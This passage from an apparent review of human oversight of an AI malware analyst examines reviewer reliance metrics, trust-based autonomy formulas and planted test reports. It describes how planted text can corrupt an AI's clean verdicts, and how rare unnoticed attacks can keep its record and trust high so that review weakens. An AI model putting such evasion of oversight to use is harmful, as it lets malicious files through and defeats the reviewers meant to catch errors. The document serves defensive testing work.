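Ana keeps 85.5 of the 90 correct conclusions and overturns 3 of the 10 wrong ones, for a total of 88.5. The AI analyst alone would have scored 90, so Ana's review slightly lowers the score. If 50 conclusions are wrong, Ana keeps 47.5 correct ones and overturns 15 wrong ones. The total of 62.5 is well above the AI analyst's 50, although Ana keeps correct conclusions and overturns wrong ones at the same rates as before.

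Ana's review raises accuracy only if more than one conclusion in seven is wrong. Several experiments in earlier sections gave people wrong advice at least half the time, so a reviewer or screen design that did well in them might lower accuracy in ordinary work.

Ana's reviews may still be worthwhile. If the 100 conclusions are all clean verdicts, she stops three malicious files and blocks 4.5 harmless ones. Her reviews then prevent more harm than they cause as long as releasing a malicious file does more than one and a half times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, which it nearly always does.

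### Whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind

The acceptance rates show how many errors get through but not why. Ana accepted seven wrong conclusions out of 10. Perhaps Ana would have reached the same wrong answer alone in five of those cases, and gave up a correct suspicion in only two. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person and the AI already agreed. The team therefore has to record the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI analyst's, and then count only the disagreements:

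*relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong*

Ana began with the right answer in five of the 10 cases and kept it in three of those, so Ana's relative self-reliance is 60%. Teaching Ana to resist the AI analyst could help in the two cases where Ana gave up the right answer. In the other five, Ana began with the wrong answer and would need better evidence or more skill at reading it.

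In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered once before seeing the advice and once after. Answering first can change how people treat the advice, so results from such experiments may not apply to reviewers who normally see the AI's verdict first.

In the datasets from Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues distinguish between general willingness to take advice and the ability to tell good advice from bad, and find both too low. Encouraging people to trust the AI more would address only their willingness, and would probably lead them to adopt more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

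*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, which gives 1.7 for these datasets. A ratio of 1 would mean that they followed both equally often. But rates of 85% for right advice and 50% for wrong advice would also give 1.7, even though people would be following wrong advice far more often than in these datasets.

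Averages can also hide the situations in which people are easiest to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with help from two AIs. When teams started with the right answer, they abandoned it for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time. That figure seems to include questions that the AIs also got right, which would keep it low. It rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. An attacker whose planted text misled two models at once would put reviewers in that position.

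For the same reason, a security team should keep separate acceptance rates for corrupted conclusions and ordinary errors. Suppose an attacker caused two of the 10 wrong conclusions Ana reviewed. She might have a 90% chance of accepting each of those two and a 65% chance of accepting each of the other eight, and the average would still be 70%.

### How a good record can mislead

Organisations often give a system more freedom as it proves accurate. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, turn this practice into formulas. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed in the past, and how certain it is. Trust then determines autonomy, the share of the work that the AI does without a human:

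*autonomy = 1 − (a × complexity + b × risk) × (1 − trust)*

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, the team chooses the weights *a* and *b*, and human involvement is 1 minus autonomy. For a task with complexity at 0.6, risk at 0.8 and both weights at 0.5, human involvement falls from 28% to 17.5% if a run of good results raises trust from 0.6 to 0.75, and it falls to zero at full trust, however risky the task.

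This is a reasonable way to hand over routine work such as blocking addresses already known to be malicious. Mohsin and colleagues recommend much less autonomy for investigating new kinds of attack, and they warn that adversarial inputs undermine trust. But their formulas have no term for an attacker, and all three components of trust can stay high during an attack. A corrupted AI analyst may explain itself fluently and report high confidence, and its record may barely change. In the earlier example, an attacker got seven of 20 malicious files past an AI analyst. If nobody discovers those seven files, the team will record the analyst's "clean" verdicts on them as correct.

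*Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) also links trust to performance, but its conclusion about frequent attacks is more reassuring. People who see an AI fail begin to ignore its advice, so conspicuous attacks weaken the attacker's later influence over them.

They explored this idea in a simulation of ten consecutive tasks, with an AI that was right 80% of the time and a human who was right 90% of the time. The human followed the AI as long as a reliance score stayed at or above 0.7. The score started at 0.8 and changed after each task:

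*new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × rating of the latest result*

The most damaging plan used two attacks rather than ten. Among the two-attack plans that Fan and colleagues compared, the most damaging had one attack at the beginning and one at the end, which gave trust time to recover in between. These results come from simulated people who follow simple rules, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how real reviewers behave.

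The argument also depends on people noticing the attack afterwards. If the human sees the failure and rates it at 0.1, the trust score drops from 0.8 to 0.66, and the human stops following the AI. If the attack succeeds unnoticed and the human rates the result at 0.9, the score rises to 0.82. A driver will probably notice when the car runs a stop sign, but a reviewer who releases a malicious file may never find out, and so may end up trusting the AI analyst slightly more.

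The type of attack therefore determines which account applies to a security team. Repeated refusals or absurd invented findings will make reviewers trust the AI analyst less, as Fan and colleagues expect. Rare false clean verdicts will not, and under a scheme of earned autonomy, reviewers will check such verdicts less every month. The attacker does not have to build up the analyst's good record, because the analyst does so every day by correctly clearing ordinary harmless files.

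There is little evidence on how real people's reliance on AI changes over time, and Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments treat it as fixed. Von Felten and colleagues tracked it across repeated trials in which 46 members of the public used an AI to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. Participants got better at adjusting their reliance over the trials when the AI had been trained on balanced data. They adjusted it less well when the training data had included too many dengue cases. An attacker who wants clean verdicts also pushes the AI analyst's errors in one direction, so reviewers may find it similarly hard to learn when to doubt it. However, this was one small study of laypeople, and the skewed errors were frequent.

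To grant autonomy safely, a team needs evidence independent of the AI analyst's apparent record. The team can test with cases whose answers it already knows, and it can cap autonomy for actions that would do serious harm, regardless of the record.

### Planting corrupted reports in real work

Airports have long tested their staff this way. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, bombs and guns rarely turn up in luggage, so screeners are more likely to miss them and get almost no feedback on their performance. Many airports therefore use software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was a test.

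*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation by which a screener's score on the planted images was higher, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high. However, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A team can use planted cases to follow changes over time, but should expect reviewers to do worse against a real attacker.

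**Realism.** In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A security report edited by hand may also look unrealistic, because its claims may not match its activity log. A better method is to plant text in a copy of a file whose behaviour the team already knows, run the AI analyst on it, and keep the report if the analyst is misled. The report, log and links will then be what a real attack would have produced.

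The test set also needs variety, because inserted cases help mainly with similar targets. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare letters but inserted cases of only one, people became no better at finding the other. A team that plants only the crude sentences found in known malware may get better at spotting only those sentences. It should also plant reports that omit a malicious function, count one source several times, or repeat an old guess as fact.

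Some planted reports should be correct so that the test also measures false alarms, for which the airport's data had no usable figures. A reviewer who rejected every report would get a perfect score on a test made up only of corrupted ones.

Airports typically insert test images into 1% to 4% of bags, and this airport aimed for 2.9%. At 3%, a team that checks 60 conclusions a day would get fewer than two tests a day. More tests would give results sooner, but each one takes the place of a real check. Frequent tests might also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. If so, results from a week of intensive testing would overstate how well reviewers perform during the rest of the year.

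**Secrecy.** The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and reviewers should also know that some reports are tests, but they should not be able to tell which ones. A strange file name or a missing entry in the mail log could reveal a test. Few people should have access to the list of tests, since an attacker who obtained it would learn which tricks the team never tests. The software also has to cancel any decision to release a test file.

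Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. A review system should therefore give no hint about whether a case is planted until the reviewer has made a final decision. It can then show what was wrong with the report and which piece of evidence would have revealed it. Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted cases help because people search better when they come to expect more targets, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Reviewers still need the feedback because their real mistakes of this kind rarely come to light.

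A planted report tests only the person who reads it. Airports also use covert tests because these cover bag searches and pat-downs as well as the X-ray image. A security team can do the equivalent by emailing itself a safely contained malicious attachment and seeing whether anybody stops it. Even excellent reviewers can miss the attachment if they check few of the AI analyst's clean verdicts. Suppose they catch 90% of the corrupted verdicts they check, but check only 60 of 970 clean verdicts, chosen at random. If the AI analyst clears the attachment, the chance that a reviewer stops it is under 6%.

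### How many tests a team needs

A reviewer who catches every one of 60 planted errors may still miss some real ones. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of getting through 60 tests without a miss would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely but possible. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

*highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

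where *n* is the number of tests. For 60 tests this is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer, except when there are very few tests.

| Tests with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the errors reviewers will face, which is never quite true because an attacker chooses the errors. If the 60 tests cover six kinds of corruption equally, reviewers have seen only ten of each and could still be missing about a quarter of any one kind. The tests also don't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of corruption that nobody thought to include.

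Imperfect scores from so few tests are also imprecise. If a team's reviewers accept 42 of 60 planted errors, their measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 80%. If a new screen design cut the true rate to 60%, the next 60 tests might not show the improvement.

Comparing individual reviewers takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. They needed roughly 100 tests per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A score that affects someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9, and reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 tests. At 1.8 tests a day, a team of four reviewers would need most of a year to give each one even 100 tests. The team would do better to pool the results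 and use them to judge the review process instead.

The number of tests needed for a given reliability rose over the four years, probably because screeners found so many of the images that their scores bunched near the top. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, and the data could not distinguish the two. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A security team should likewise retire test reports that everybody catches, and be cautious about treating a rising score as a sign of improvement.

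### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the idea of calibrated trust is itself confused, because the usual definition, following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. For example, when 10 of the AI's 100 conclusions are wrong, Ana does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that Ana should follow it more. But Ana also accepts seven of the 10 wrong conclusions, which suggests following it less.

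Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating two losses: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Carla agrees with the AI exactly as often as Ana but gets nine more answers right, so Ana's main problem is discrimination. The full method compares reviewers with the best score anyone could get from the information available, which may be well below Carla's.

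Comparing trust and trustworthiness on mismatched scales can produce a false finding that trust is miscalibrated. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. Because the two scales did not match, every recorded session began with a finding of too little trust, before the user and the AI had exchanged any messages. A security team would make the same mistake if a manager concluded that reviewers should trust an AI analyst more because they rated their trust at 70 out of 100 and the analyst was 90% accurate.

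Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*: calibration assumes that somebody can establish whether the advice was right, that this standard stays fixed, and that everyone already knows the goals and the options. In their example, a hiker asks an AI for the shorter of two paths as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is injured. Checking whether the hiker's trust was calibrated would miss the problem, which was the choice of question.

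Defenders of calibration can answer that the alternatives to measuring it are worse. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) repeats the argument researchers have made since the 1980s that designers have to measure trust before they can correct too much or too little of it. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) judges calibration only by how much it improves decisions, which avoids having to measure a mental state. Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but they object to applying it everywhere. They say Guo and colleagues' method works only once someone has defined the problem.

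Much of a reviewer's work is well defined in this sense. For example, a program either contains reachable code that opens a network connection or it doesn't, so a team can measure how often reviewers accept false claims about it. Deciding whether to release the file, or what to investigate next, is more like the hiker's problem. A reviewer could correctly accept that a program contacts no server and still make a bad decision if the danger is that it deletes files. High scores on planted reports would not rule out this weakness unless some of the reports were true but answered the wrong question.

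Oversight can also rely less on anyone's ability to judge advice. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. In their ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, though it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person supported the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the AI's advice changed their answer to match it.

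The method did worse when the AI was wrong, with the second person overruling the AI in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received its advice directly. Accuracy rose overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The method is poorly suited to clean verdicts that an attacker may have corrupted, since the second person would often release a file that the first had correctly suspected. A team could still use it for most disagreements, but hold any file that either person considers suspicious until someone has examined it fully.
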